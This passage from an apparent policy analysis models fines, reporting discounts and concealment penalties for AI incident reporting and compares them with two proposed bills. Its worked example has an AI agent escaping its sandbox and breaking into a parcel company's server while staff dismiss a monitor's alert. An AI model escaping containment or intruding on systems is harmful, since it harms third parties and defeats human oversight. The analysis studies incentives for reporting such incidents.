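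The discount should apply only to the fine for the reported incident, so that no developer can build up credit by staging harmless escapes.

### Three developers and the same break-in

Suppose three developers each have an agent that breaks into a parcel company's server. In each case, a monitor flags the agent, staff dismiss the alert, and an engineer finds the break-in two days later.

The first developer reports the next day, three days after the alert. It admits that staff dismissed the alert, warns the parcel company, gives the inspector its logs and repairs the sandbox within a month. It scores 100% and receives the full 80% discount, so it pays $2 million.

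The second developer waits 40 days, then reports the break-in without mentioning the alert. The parcel company has noticed nothing, so the largest available discount is 40%. The inspector finds the alert in the logs and concludes that the people who wrote the report never asked the monitoring team about it. The report scores 50%, so the discount falls to 20% and the developer pays $8 million.

The second developer would have paid $60 million if the inspector had found that it left out the alert on purpose. With $52 million depending on what a few people knew, the developer would fight hard to show that the omission was careless. The inspector would need staff messages as well as system logs to decide.

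The third developer's managers file the engineer's note and tell nobody. A year later, the engineer goes to the regulator. The developer then co-operates fully but still pays the whole $10 million, plus the extra $50 million for concealment.

A reward could encourage the engineer to come forward. The Justice Department pays up to 30% for reports of antitrust crimes, and at that rate the engineer could receive as much as $18 million. A flat concealment fine also gives the engineer no financial reason to wait. Under the two bills, the fine would grow each day, and a percentage reward would grow with it.

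The table compares the scheme's fines with the largest fines each bill would allow for late reporting. It assumes that the Secretary had listed the models under Moran's bill, that the break-in counted as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, and that the bills' deadlines ran from the day the engineer found the break-in.

| Developer | Invented scheme, total fine | AI Incident Reporting Act, maximum for lateness | FRONTIER Act, maximum for lateness |
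|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, full report | $2 million | None | None |
| Partial report after 40 days | $8 million | $66 million | $37 million |
| Concealed for a year | $60 million | $716 million | $362 million |

California's current law probably doesn't require developers to report the break-in, so each of the three developers could owe at most $1 million, for breaking a promise to investigate alerts. The developer that hid the break-in for a year would face the same maximum penalty as the one that reported it the next day.

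The bills' daily fines could also discourage late reports. Moran's bill lets officials use a report to prove that it was late, so the second developer would risk a fine of up to $66 million by coming forward. The Secretary could impose much less, but managers who had missed the deadline might not want to rely on that. Developers would have a better reason to come forward if guidance promised a small fixed fine for late reports made before anyone else knew.

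### When the scheme would work

Suppose each developer also expects $4 million in follow-on costs, and a hidden incident has a 20% chance of being discovered. Discovery would cost the developer $64 million, so silence costs $12.8 million on average. The prompt, full report costs $6 million including the follow-on costs. A full report after 40 days would cost $10 million, and the second developer's careless report costs $12 million. All three cost less than silence, and the developer saves money by reporting faster and more thoroughly.

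The scheme would not weaken deterrence in this example. Without any discount or concealment fine, a developer could stay silent, and an escape would cost it $2.8 million on average. Under the scheme, the cheapest option for a developer that knows about the escape costs $6 million, so it has more reason to build a secure sandbox.

Concealment may be hard to prove. If the regulator could prove it in only half of the hidden incidents that came to light, silence would cost $7.8 million on average. A prompt, full report would still be cheaper, but a report after 40 days would not. If ten employees knew about the incident, making the chance of exposure 52% as in the earlier example, the original average cost of silence would rise to about $33 million.

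A developer that never opened its logs would avoid the concealment fine and expect to lose only $2.8 million. The statute would therefore need a separate penalty for failing to review them. If that penalty were $20 million, not reviewing the logs would cost $6.8 million on average, compared with $6 million for finding the incident and reporting it promptly. Reviewing the logs would then save the developer money only if the review itself cost less than the $800,000 difference.

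The scheme would fail if follow-on costs exceeded $12.5 million, because even a prompt, full report would then cost a developer more than silence. At $50 million, reporting costs $52 million, compared with an average of $22 million for staying silent. A use restriction like the one in Moran's bill could make reporting cheaper than silence again, but only if it cut the reporting developer's follow-on costs from $50 million to less than $20 million.
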